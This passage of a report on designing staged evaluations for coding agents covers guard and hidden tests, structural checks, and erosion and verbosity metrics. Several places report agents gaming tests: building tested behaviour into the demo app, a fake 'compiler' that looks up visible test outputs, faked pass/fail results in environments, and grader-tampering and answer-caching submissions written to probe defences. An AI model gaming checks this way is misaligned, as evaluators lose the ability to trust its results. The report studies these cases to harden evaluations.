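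In seven of the 12 runs, however, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration application. The library either lacked that behaviour or contained a version that nothing used. One run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. To confirm what they had read in the code, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT run, but 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose application used the library.

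The experiment is small and covers one task in one harness. It also depends on a particular weakness, since the agent wrote both the library and the application used to test it. Hiding the test code did not help, and a second hidden set run through the same application would also have passed. An evaluator could avoid the problem by supplying the application. Ma and colleagues had to do this for the runs without test access, and wrote six versions by hand because each agent had designed its library differently. To automate this, an evaluator would have to specify the library's interface in the instruction. A guard test has to use the public interface of the thing the user asked for.

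#### A small visible guard and a larger hidden set

Some evaluators show no tests, as in SlopCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that grow step by step. The usual compromise is to show a few tests and grade with a larger hidden set. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which applies the idea to the instructions of AI agents rather than to code, makes 40–70% of the tests visible. The visible set contains the main example of each behaviour, and the hidden set contains variants, boundary cases, and checks that a given change in the input produces the right change in the output.

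For step 4 of the notes program, the test shown earlier could be the visible guard. The hidden tests might use different words, give two notes the same tag, or check that `notes list` still prints tagged notes. These checks all follow from the instructions so far. A hidden test that adds a requirement, such as ignoring capitalization in tags, would be as unfair as the scikit-learn test.

The hidden tests catch errors that the public tests miss. In one Multi-step SWE task, an agent wrote an engine that arranges the elements of a web page. The engine passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two of the public tests covered the affected kind of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

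*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used this split on 30 large programming tasks. Its visible tests check each feature separately, while its hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, visible tests might check joining and grouping data one at a time, and a hidden test would do both in one query. Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often much lower, by 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution.

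*SpecBench* calls this difference a measure of reward hacking, meaning the pursuit of a score at the expense of the real task. Some runs fit that description, including one in which the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would produce the same gap. *OWE-Bench* (2026) warns that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder. Where a reference design exists, it compares the agent's gap with that design's gap. In a staged evaluation, the author can use a large gap to choose which steps to read closely, but can't tell from the gap alone why the agent failed them.

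After grading a step, the author can also leave its tests in the workspace for the agent to use later. However, Cuadron and Gupta tried something similar and found that it lowered GLM-5.2's success on the next request by 4 to 5 points.

### Checking the tests before any model runs

The author should test the tests before spending money on agents. The first check needs a reference solution for every step. The author runs every set of tests on the code from every step and compares the results with a table of what should happen:

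| Tests written for | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: add and list | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Step 3: choose a back end | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Step 4: tag and search | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Step 6: export | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |

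Steps 2 and 5 have no row because they only reorganise the code and add no fail-to-pass tests of behaviour. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* applies the same pattern by requiring new checks to fail on the previous reference version and pass on the new one and all later ones.

An unexpected pass usually means that a test does not exercise the new behaviour, or that an earlier step already provides it. An unexpected failure may come from a mistake in the reference solution or from a later step that deliberately changes old behaviour. In the second case, the author has to retire the outdated test at that step. Such changes are common in real projects. By the twentieth request in the sequences built by Cuadron and Gupta, the developers' own later changes had invalidated 24.5% of the earlier fail-to-pass tests.

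A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the requirement, such as a missing package. Cuadron and Gupta therefore separated errors in running the tests from real failures, and ran each version of the code three times to catch tests with unstable results.

Cuadron and Gupta's project also shows why this check has to run outside the environment it is testing. Of 397 software environments, 225 passed without repair, and a language model repaired another 167. An audit then found environments with faked results. Some contained code that changed a test's "pass" to a "fail" so that it would look like a proper fail-to-pass test. Cuadron and Gupta discarded all 32 flagged environments and moved the grader into a separate container.

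#### Independent authors

The table cannot reveal a misunderstanding that the tests and the reference solution share. If one person writes both and wrongly assumes that tags are case-insensitive, the tests still pass. Separate authors who work only from the instruction are more likely to expose the mistake, so *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* uses them.

A language model can be the second author, but its tests need checking too. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone. The correct human solution passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites, depending on the model.

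It takes less effort to have models attempt each step without seeing the tests and then examine the steps that none of them solve. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, 20.1% of the final specifications remained unsolved after two models had made eight attempts each. Failure alone does not show whether a step is hard or unfair, so models from three developers compared each specification with its tests and looked for missing information. The researchers had specifications rewritten until all three approved. However, these models had seen the hidden tests, and the planned human review had not yet taken place.

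#### Correct alternatives and deliberate faults

Next, the author should run the tests on correct solutions that differ from the reference. For the notes program, these might include one that keeps each note in a separate file and one that keeps all the notes in a single file. If the tests reject either, they are too strict. This check matters most after the author adds tests to catch more errors. The first strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* fit the reference solution too closely in 53 of the 500 tasks, and its developers had to revise or remove those tests.

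In a staged evaluation, an alternative solution used to check the tests should cover several steps. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 14 sequences after finding hidden tests that a model passed when it started from the developers' earlier code but failed when it started from its own. The tests depended on how the developers had built an earlier step, though the specification did not require building it that way. Cuadron and Gupta discovered this only after running the models, but a test author could find such tests in advance by writing a complete second solution, from step 1 onwards, in a different style.

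Deliberately faulty solutions check for the opposite error, where the tests accept wrong code. *SWE-ABS* generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests to reject them. For step 4, the author could write a search that prints every note, one that looks only at the newest note, and one that works only with the text file. The share of these that pass is only a rough estimate of the 20% in the earlier calculation, because agents may make mistakes that the author did not think of.

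Every such set of faults should include an empty submission, which must fail, and the reference solution with the new work removed, which must bring back the original failure. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, included both checks in a system that builds benchmarks automatically. When they examined the 198 tasks it built, 91% met all their criteria, but they still found six tasks with defective checking scripts when they inspected 40 more closely.

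#### Attempts to pass without doing the work

Finally, whoever writes the tests should try to cheat them. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders with submissions designed to earn credit without doing the work, and several succeeded against early versions. Some interfered with the grading process so that it reported success. Others found the expected answers on the machine, passed off an existing program as the agent's own, or turned off the warnings that a check was looking for. One stored its answers to repeated inputs, so an encryption function appeared 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

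Zeng and colleagues added a defence after each successful attack and checked that the reference solutions still passed. Their graders now rebuild the program from source in a separate container. The agent's code runs there without permission to read the answers or change the score. Where speed matters, the inputs change on every call. A step also fails if fewer tests run than expected, so an agent can't pass by stopping a test from running.

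Defences can also be too strict, so Cuadron and Gupta checked that theirs gave zero to twenty kinds of cheating and full credit to five unusual but legitimate submissions. They acknowledge that a program can always recognise particular inputs and treat them specially. Hiding the inputs makes this harder because the agent has to guess them.

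## Designing steps that separate organisation, architecture and functionality

Guard tests can be fair and hard to cheat but still not show which kind of work an agent does badly. To show this, each step must exercise mainly one kind of work, and its tests must fail when that work is missing or wrong. This is easy for functionality, harder for organisation and hardest for architecture. In the notes program, step 2 separates storage (organisation), step 3 puts it behind an interface (architecture) and step 4 adds tags and search (functionality).

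### Functionality: searching by tag

The search test shown earlier for step 4 is fail-to-pass, so passing it means the agent added the requested behaviour, at least in the cases the test covers.

The test does not check how the agent built the search. One solution might send every search through the storage interface from step 3, while another might have the search command open the text file or the database directly. Both print the right notes, but the second partly undoes the architecture, because two parts of the program now contain database code. The author can catch this by including structural checks from earlier steps in the cumulative tests. If step 3 came with a rule that only storage code may use the database library, the second solution would break that rule even though its search works.

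A failed search test is also ambiguous, because the search may be wrong or the interface from step 3 may have no way of saving a tag. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) narrows down such failures with five browser tests for each new request on a web application. Three check the new function, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. Each request also includes any records its tests need, so that a failure to create test data does not look like a failure of the new feature.

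### Organisation: moving storage into its own module

Because step 2 changes no behaviour, the test for adding and listing notes can only catch regressions. To show that the agent did the work, the author needs a structural check, which examines the code instead of running the program.

Suppose the program's code is in a folder called `notes_app`. The instruction could say that all code for reading and writing notes must move to `notes_app/storage/`, that no code elsewhere may open files, and that the storage code must not print anything. Python's `ast` library, which turns source code into a tree that a program can search, is enough to check these rules:

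```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

APP = Path("notes_app")
FILE_CALLS = {"open", "read_text", "write_text"}

def calls(path):
    tree = ast.parse(path.read_text())
    return {getattr(node.func, "id", getattr(node.func, "attr", ""))
            for node in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(node, ast.Call)}

def test_storage_is_separate():
    inside, outside = set(), set()
    for path in APP.rglob("*.py"):
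        in_storage = path.relative_to(APP).parts[0] == "storage"
        (inside if in_storage else outside).update(calls(path))
    assert inside & FILE_CALLS and "print" not in inside
    assert not outside & FILE_CALLS
```

The test lists the functions called inside and outside the storage folder. An agent fails if it does nothing or if it copies the storage code but leaves the original in place. An agent that moves the whole program into the folder breaks the rule about printing. The instruction names a folder rather than a single file so that the check stays valid at step 3, when an agent may reasonably give each back end its own file.

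The check only matches names, so it misses less common ways of opening a file. It also doesn't measure the new module's quality, so a storage folder full of confusing, repetitive code passes.

A careful agent may already have separated storage from the rest of the program at step 1. If it used the required folder, the structural check passes before step 2 begins, and step 2 measures nothing. The author can leave the step out of that agent's score, or give every agent the same untidy code to reorganise. The second option makes the results comparable, but each agent no longer works on its own program.

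ArkBench, a small benchmark Valente built to test the Ark agent, combines behavioural and structural checks in this way. Its tasks are three bug fixes, three refactorings and four new features, all for a small online shop. In the refactoring tasks, the agent has to extract a duplicated calculation into a shared function, move a price-formatting function to its own file, and rename a public search function. The behavioural tests must pass before and after the change, while hidden scripts check that the new function exists, that the code has moved or that the old name is gone.

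Ark, running GPT-5.4-mini, completed all four features and two of the three refactorings. In the rename task, it changed the function's definition and the visible test but missed some of the places that used the old name. The visible tests passed, but the hidden ones stopped with an import error. This is a typical organisation failure, but it is weak evidence that refactoring is harder than adding features, because a single failure placed at random among the seven tasks would land on a refactoring 43% of the time. Valente ran each task only once, starting from a fresh copy of the shop each time.

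Organisation tasks also vary widely in difficulty. *SWE Atlas* (2026) divides refactoring into four operations and reports results for four leading combinations of model and harness. Moving code to a better place was the easiest, with success rates of 57–67%. On breaking up a large, tangled piece of code, newer models reached 49–51% and older ones 34%. An evaluation whose organisation steps only move files could therefore miss most of the difference between models.

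Step 2 also tells the agent exactly what to reorganise, so it tests whether the agent can carry out a reorganisation but not whether it would notice the need for one. In *CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark of 100 refactoring tasks, leading agents scored up to 70% on a measure of alignment when the instructions described the refactoring in detail, but under 8% when they had to work out what needed changing. An open request such as "make this code easier to extend" would test that judgement, but many results would be acceptable, and no short list of import rules could cover them all.

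### Architecture: putting storage behind an interface

Step 3 mixes architecture with functionality. The agent has to design an interface and write a database back end, and a user can observe the result by changing the `NOTES_BACKEND` setting. If the test fails, the cause may be a wrong database query even though the design is fine.

The author could split the step. The agent would first add the database as a second back end, which is functionality, and then route every command through one interface. The second request changes no behaviour, so its tests look just like those of an organisation step, but later steps depend on the interface it creates. Whether a request counts as architecture therefore depends partly on the steps that follow it.

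#### A direct test

The simplest way to test the interface is to specify it. The instruction could require a function `open_store(backend, folder)` that returns an object with the methods `save` and `load`:

```python
import pytest
from notes_app.storage import open_store

@pytest.mark.parametrize("backend", ["file", "database"])
def test_store_keeps_notes(tmp_path, backend):
    open_store(backend, tmp_path).save("buy milk")
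    assert open_store(backend, tmp_path).load() == ["buy milk"]
```

The test opens the store twice to check that it saves notes. It does not use the commands, so a failure is easy to locate. It needs a companion rule, such as allowing only files in the storage folder to import the database library `sqlite3`. Otherwise the agent could build a correct store that no command uses.

Passing these tests shows that the agent can build a specified architecture, not that it could have designed one.

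#### An indirect test

Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the design to the agent and test that design with a later request that is easy only if the design was sound. For example, a new step 7 could require a third back end that keeps each note in a separate file. If every command reaches storage through one interface, the agent only has to write one new file and register it, whereas it has to change adding, listing, searching and exporting if each has a separate branch for each back end.

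A capable agent may make all four changes and pass, so the author also has to record how much work the step took, such as the number of existing files changed or the tokens used. These figures can be misleading, because an agent that repairs a poor design before adding the new back end will change more files than one that adds a third set of branches, even though many developers would prefer the repair.

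Some design faults show up in behaviour. In the web applications that Claude Haiku 4.5 built for Nukrai and colleagues, each page often kept its own copy of the data, so records added by one request never appeared on pages that later requests introduced. A test can detect this fault without referring to any part of the code by adding a record on one page and looking for it on another.

Before relying on step 7, the author should check that the design affects its results at all. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) has a suitable method. It uses six pairs of repositories, each with a cleaner and a less clean version of the code, and gives agents the same 33 tasks on both. Each task involves the parts of the code where the two versions differ most. The hidden tests use only the public interface, and the reference solution must pass them on both versions.

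The author would write two versions of the notes program that behave identically after step 6, one with a storage interface and one with branches in every command. Several agents would then attempt step 7 from each. If they succeed equally often and do the same amount of work, the author cannot use step 7 to judge whether an agent's earlier design was good. If the branched version takes them much more work, the author can reasonably use the amount of work as a measure of architecture, and has some idea of how large a difference to expect.

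### How much structure to prescribe

The direct and indirect tests run into the same dilemma from opposite sides. A test that names a module or a function signature has already made part of the design. A purely behavioural test leaves the design to the agent, but when it fails, it can't show whether the design or the code inside it was wrong. The choice is a matter of degree, as three versions of step 3 show:

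| What the instruction fixes | Example check | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and settings | With the database selected, `notes list` prints the saved notes | The whole internal design |
| A boundary | Only files in `notes_app/storage/` import `sqlite3` | Which functions cross the boundary, and what they do |
| Names and signatures | `open_store("database", folder).load()` returns the saved notes | The code inside each function |

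Existing benchmarks differ widely in how much of the code's interface they specify. *FeatureArc* provides an interface contract at every stage, with the names, signatures, constants and error messages needed to use the new behaviour. SlopCodeBench provides only the commands or web addresses through which other programs use the software. According to Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, giving agents a function signature would "mask the signal we want to measure", because choosing the architecture is part of the task. Nukrai and colleagues also never specify files, components or class names.

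*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a prescribed interface helps. The benchmark contains 200 feature-building tasks from 24 Python projects, and each instruction normally gives the signature and import path of every function that the tests call. When the researchers removed these details from a subset of 30 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 10.0% to 3.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 16.7%. These drops amount to two tasks for Gemini 3 Pro and one for GPT-5.1-Codex, though the paper calls them a marked decline. The result is also weak evidence about design ability, because if the tests still called the functions by their original names, an agent could fail just by choosing different ones.

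Prescribing structure through detailed interfaces may also make weak and strong models look more alike at architecture than they are. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) described the same seven-part task-management program in five formats and gave them to six models, with three attempts per combination. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, built 33% of the required web routes from a prose description and 100% from typed interface definitions with explicit import rules. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, average quality differed by only 0.17 points on a ten-point scale between the best and worst formats.

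Visible tests can have a similar effect even when the instruction leaves the design open. In the Thoughtworks trial described in *TDD inside the agent loop*, agents told to use TDD tended to keep whatever design their first test fixed. This explanation comes from a language model that read the run records, so it is only a hypothesis. It is still a good reason to keep any visible tests for steps 1 and 2 at the level of commands, so that they do not suggest a storage design before step 3.

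For an architecture step, specifying only a boundary is often a reasonable compromise. The check can detect misplaced database code, and the agent still has to design the interface. But the evaluation author should test such rules on real code first. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) took 184 dependency rules from instruction files that developers had written for their coding agents and turned them into automatic import checks. In 33 cases (18%), the project's code already broke the rule on the day the rule was written. An author who takes rules from a project's documentation could therefore fail agents for code they never touched. Running each rule on the step's starting code and on the reference solution would reveal such problems.

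### Evidence from partial separations

*Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of structure and functionality. Agents had to build a web server for publishing articles and comments. The required behaviour and the suite of 291 assertions that tested it stayed the same, while the structural requirements varied. The instruction could require a layered architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (ORM), which is a library that lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects. Eight web frameworks and ten combinations of requirements gave 80 tasks.

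Static checks enforced the structure. For the layered architecture, the code had to contain folders for at least three of four prescribed layers, and no lower layer could import from a higher one. The checks accepted several names for each layer, such as "routes", "handlers" or "views". A program that broke any structural rule scored zero.

The more capable combinations of model and harness scored on average 30 percentage points lower on tasks with all three structural requirements than on tasks with none. Ghimire and Damian cite the drop as 27 points, but the original paper gives 30. The structural checks accounted for little of the drop, which was still 28 points without the rule that sets a score to zero. The agents mostly built the required structure, but their programs behaved incorrectly.

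In a staged evaluation, difficulty with structure can appear as failed behavioural tests even when the structural checks pass. Counting only broken import rules as architecture failures would miss nearly all of this difficulty.

To find the cost of each requirement, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in that requirement alone:

| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed (percentage points) |
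|---|---|
| Layered architecture | −9.1 ± 1.6 |
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 ± 2.5 |
| SQLite database | −14.3 ± 2.5 |
| ORM for Python (SQLAlchemy) | −1.5 ± 2.1 |
| ORM for JavaScript (Sequelize) | −0.6 ± 2.2 |

The database requirements caused the largest drop, but they add working code as well as a design rule, because an agent without them could keep the articles in memory. The database in step 3 of the notes program also adds both. Wrong queries and database errors were among the main causes of failure. The nine-point drop from the layered architecture is therefore a better estimate of the effect of structure alone.

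The effect of requiring an architecture seems to depend on the model. On a smaller set of tasks, adding only the layered architecture raised MiniMax-M2.5's score from 88.6% to 92.5% in one harness and from 95.6% to 97.0% in another, while GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.2% to 49.3%. These figures come from four tasks per condition, and the agents built each program in one go, not in steps. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would be good evidence that working within an architecture is partly a separate ability.

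At the first level of FeatureBench (Zhou et al.), agents add a feature to an existing repository. At the second, they build the feature from scratch without seeing the repository. Comparing the levels does little to separate architecture from functionality, because the instructions specify the interface at both. The second level mostly tests whether an agent can work without the surrounding code.

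The paper concludes that building from scratch is harder, but its results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 11.4% of the first-level tasks and 8.8% of the second-level ones, which require building from scratch. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 13.9% and 5.9%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better from scratch. The percentages imply that there were only 34 second-level tasks, so 5.9% is two tasks. In four of the seven combinations of model and harness, agents also passed a larger share of the individual tests when building from scratch.

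EvoWeb tests new functions separately from their integration into earlier work. Nukrai and colleagues ran agents through sequences of ten requests for each of 32 web applications and scored them from 0 to 1. The score counts working functionality only up to the point where a user would have lost patience with the results. The average across eight models was 0.58 for features from earlier requests, 0.55 for new functions and 0.51 for integration, and every model's scores followed the same order. Among the last three requests in each sequence, those that depended on more earlier features had lower scores.

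Integration comes closest of the three to testing architecture indirectly, because it depends on how the agent arranged its earlier code. But an integration test also fails if the earlier feature is missing or broken, even if the new feature would have been easy to connect to it, so part of the 0.04 gap may have nothing to do with design.

### Distinct abilities or convenient labels

Zhang and colleagues name the three kinds of work in SWE-Flow but do not report results for each. Among benchmarks with results, *ProjDevBench* has the most similar division. It evaluates architecture design, functional correctness and the iterative refinement of solutions on 20 programming problems. Refinement here means improving a solution over several attempts, not organising code. No published study appears to have tested whether the three kinds of work require distinct abilities.

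Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is named after. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) compares how seven coding benchmarks describe their tasks and finds that their categories differ. It recommends interpreting scores in terms of the specific capabilities the tasks exercise. On that view, an evaluator can report that an agent failed two of three organisation steps but needs further evidence to conclude that it is bad at organisation.

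The labels can be hard to apply. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, separates feature tasks from refactoring tasks, but one of the feature tasks that every agent failed is called `feature_codegen_refactor`. Several agents did better on the refactoring tasks than on the feature tasks, but there are only five refactoring tasks. Codex 5.5 solved three of them, compared with 59% of the feature tasks. With so few tasks, its true success rate on refactoring could plausibly be between 23% and 88%.

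The EvoWeb scores are weak evidence that writing new functions and integrating code depend on a single ability. Across the eight models, the published scores for the two have a correlation of 0.99, but this is partly because both scores stop giving credit at the same point in each run. The models also range from very weak to very strong, and over such a range almost any two measures of programming will agree.

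#### A crossed experiment

A better test would vary the three kinds of work independently while keeping the program the same. The notes program could start with two working back ends, all its code in one file and no tags. The request could then include any combination of three demands:

- add tags and search (functionality)
- move the storage code into its own folder (organisation)
- route every command through one storage interface (architecture)

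This gives seven requests, excluding the one with no demands. The same behavioural tests for notes would apply to all seven, with the tag tests and structural checks added where needed. The author could then compare pairs of requests that differ in one demand, as in the study by Dente and colleagues. The experiment would need several such programs, since one storage module cannot represent all organisation work.

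If adding the organisation demand lowers every agent's success rate by the same amount, organisation makes a step harder but does not distinguish one agent from another. For a separate ability, some agents must lose consistently more than others. A simple statistical model expresses the difference. Let *p* be the probability that agent *i* passes step *j*, which belongs to kind of work *k*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *aᵢ* − *dⱼ* + *sᵢₖ*

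The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. On the right, *aᵢ* is the agent's general ability, *dⱼ* is the difficulty of the step, and *sᵢₖ* is the agent's strength or weakness at that kind of work. A request with several demands would have one *s* term for each demand. If all the *s* terms are close to zero, one general ability explains the results and the three kinds of work are only labels. If they are clearly different from zero and stay the same when the agents work on a new set of programs, the labels reflect real differences between the agents.

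#### Correlations across many agents

The second kind of evidence would come from running many agents on many steps of each kind. If organisation is a distinct ability, an agent's results on one set of organisation steps should predict its results on another set of organisation steps better than its results on functionality steps do.

The testing method can distort this comparison. Structural checks usually grade organisation and behavioural tests grade functionality, so two organisation scores might agree only because both depend on attention to file names and import rules. The study should therefore measure each kind of work in more than one way. For organisation, it could combine import checks, a measure of how much work a later change takes, and human reviewers' judgement. These measures may disagree, since Canedo found a correlation of only 0.21 between automatic checks of architectural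 rules and a language model's ratings of how well the code followed them.

Noise causes the opposite error. A score based on a few steps varies from run to run, which lowers its correlation with other scores. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If a functionality score has a reliability of 0.8 and an organisation score based on only a few steps has 0.5, two perfectly correlated abilities would show a correlation of √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63. An evaluator who ignored this might mistake one ability for two.

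The number of agents also affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. With eight agents, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.22 to 0.96. With 50 agents, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 0.88. Both ranges assume that the agents are independent, and 50 agents built by putting each of five models into ten harnesses would provide much less information than 50 separately trained models.

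## Measuring code structure that tests cannot see

A structural check such as the storage-folder rule shows only whether the code meets one requirement the author thought of in advance. An agent can obey that rule and still put the rest of the program in one tangled function, and the behavioural tests will pass as long as the program prints the right notes. To follow how code changes from step to step, an evaluator also needs measures that apply to any design.

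*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) shows how much code structure can vary between programs that behave similarly. It gives agents a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code, and asks them to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. The hidden tests compare only behaviour, so agents can choose any language and design.

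For the structural comparison, Yang and colleagues kept the 207 solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median solution had 3 code files and 1,173 lines, while the original programs had 15 files and 3,068 lines. Four models examined more closely wrote 10–29% as many functions as the human developers, and the models' functions were 8–62% longer on average.

Part of this gap arises because some solutions lacked features of the original and half of all runs used a different programming language, often Python, which tends to need fewer lines. A single file is also not a serious problem if nobody has to extend the program, and ProgramBench has no later steps that would show the added difficulty.

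Structure can get worse while the code still works. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three strong models sometimes lost points for the code they wrote, and in 85–98% of those cases they lost points only for structural quality.

### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. "Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality output. The benchmark has 36 handwritten problems with 3 to 8 steps each, for a total of 196 steps. During development, the researchers dropped problems that did not test design decisions or that leading agents could solve in one go.

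The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later step it receives a new instruction and its own code from the step before, but not the earlier conversation. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple text patterns.
2. Add support for JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders that can stand for any expression.
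4. Add rules for selecting parts of the code, and automatic fixes.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at step 1 has to rework it at steps 2 and 5, while one that gives each language its own component mostly has to add components. The sequence therefore tests architecture indirectly, in the same way as the third back end proposed for the notes program.

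The instructions specify only the program's external interface. Agents see a few examples but never the tests, which ignore harmless differences in formatting and ordering.

Orlanski and colleagues sort the tests into four groups. Core tests check behaviour that the instruction states or shows, error tests check how the program handles failures, and functionality tests check the remaining behaviour thoroughly. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier steps. From these groups they calculate three scores:

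- The strict score counts a step only if the program passes every test, including the regression tests.
- The isolated score leaves out the regression tests.
- The core score requires only the core tests.

Suppose an agent mishandles an unusual JavaScript file at step 2 of 5 and never fixes the error, but does everything else correctly. It gets strict credit only for step 1 and isolated credit for every step except step 2. If no core test covers that file, it gets core credit for all five steps.

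### Erosion and verbosity

SlopCodeBench has two structural measures that don't depend on the tests. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complex functions. It is calculated from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each decision, such as an "if" or a loop, adds 1.

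Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For example, take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| C | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |

Only C is above the cutoff, so erosion is 150/196, or 0.77. If the agent splits C into two functions of 50 lines with a complexity of 8 each, erosion falls to zero, even though the program makes the same decisions. If C instead had a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero, but one more "if" would put C above the cutoff and raise erosion to 110/156, or 0.71.

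Splitting C may well be an improvement if the two halves do separate jobs and have clear names. But cutting the function at an arbitrary line would improve the score just as much. The score also doesn't depend on how functions are divided among files, so a program made of small functions scores zero whether they are in one file or twenty. Erosion therefore covers only part of code organisation, and it does not measure the interfaces between components.

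The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. People on social media often complain about some of these patterns in AI-written code. If 30 of a program's 200 lines match a pattern and 40 are duplicates, including 10 that are both, verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

Verbosity scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the measure. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, lists 341 patterns rather than 137. It gives GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.319, but an earlier copy of the page gave 0.269 for what appears to be the same run. Erosion was 0.494 in both copies.

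### Results over successive steps

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models from spring 2026 or earlier. None completed every step of any problem. Erosion rose during 77% of runs through a problem, and verbosity rose during 75.5%.

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last step, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

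The first two rows of this table come from the paper and the rest from the leaderboard, which includes newer models. The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort | Strict (%) | Isolated (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
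| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8 | 29.1 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The newer models pass more core tests, but the best strict score has barely changed and erosion has not consistently fallen. Effort seems to matter as much as the model's generation. With Claude Opus 5.5, raising effort from medium to extra high cut erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and roughly quadrupled the cost. The strict score fell slightly, by three of the 196 steps.

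#### Comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories to find out whether these levels are unusual. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. The human repositories were often much larger, so size alone does not explain the agents' higher scores.

The comparison over time is weaker. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories with enough data, compared with 77% for the agents, but the gap for verbosity was smaller, at 68% and 75.5%. The paper also reports that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code, but that figure compares growth per agent step with growth between commits sampled from a human project's history. Each agent step adds a whole feature to a small new program. The human projects were also ones that people had kept maintaining, and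 badly structured projects may be more likely to be abandoned.

A high verbosity score does not always mean that code was written carelessly. The machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.451, about the same as the average agent, because it implements each family of models separately.

#### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for cleaner code. One listed habits to avoid, such as deep nesting and very large functions, and the other told the agent to plan before writing. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, the prompts improved the code's initial quality, but quality then generally declined at about the same rate as without them. With the first prompt, however, GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last steps.

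Feedback during the work has a much larger effect. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) used a harness that measured the code every time the agent changed it, listed any changed functions with a complexity above 6, and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group received equally frequent reminders without the measurements. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 with the reminders and almost zero with the measurements. For all four models tested, average erosion with the measurements stayed at or below 0.022 at every step.

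Much of this improvement came from splitting functions. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion after merging functions used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8–18% of the difference between the two groups remained. The same models' programs also contained 14–21% fewer branches, so the code did become somewhat simpler.

### Whether poor structure makes later steps fail

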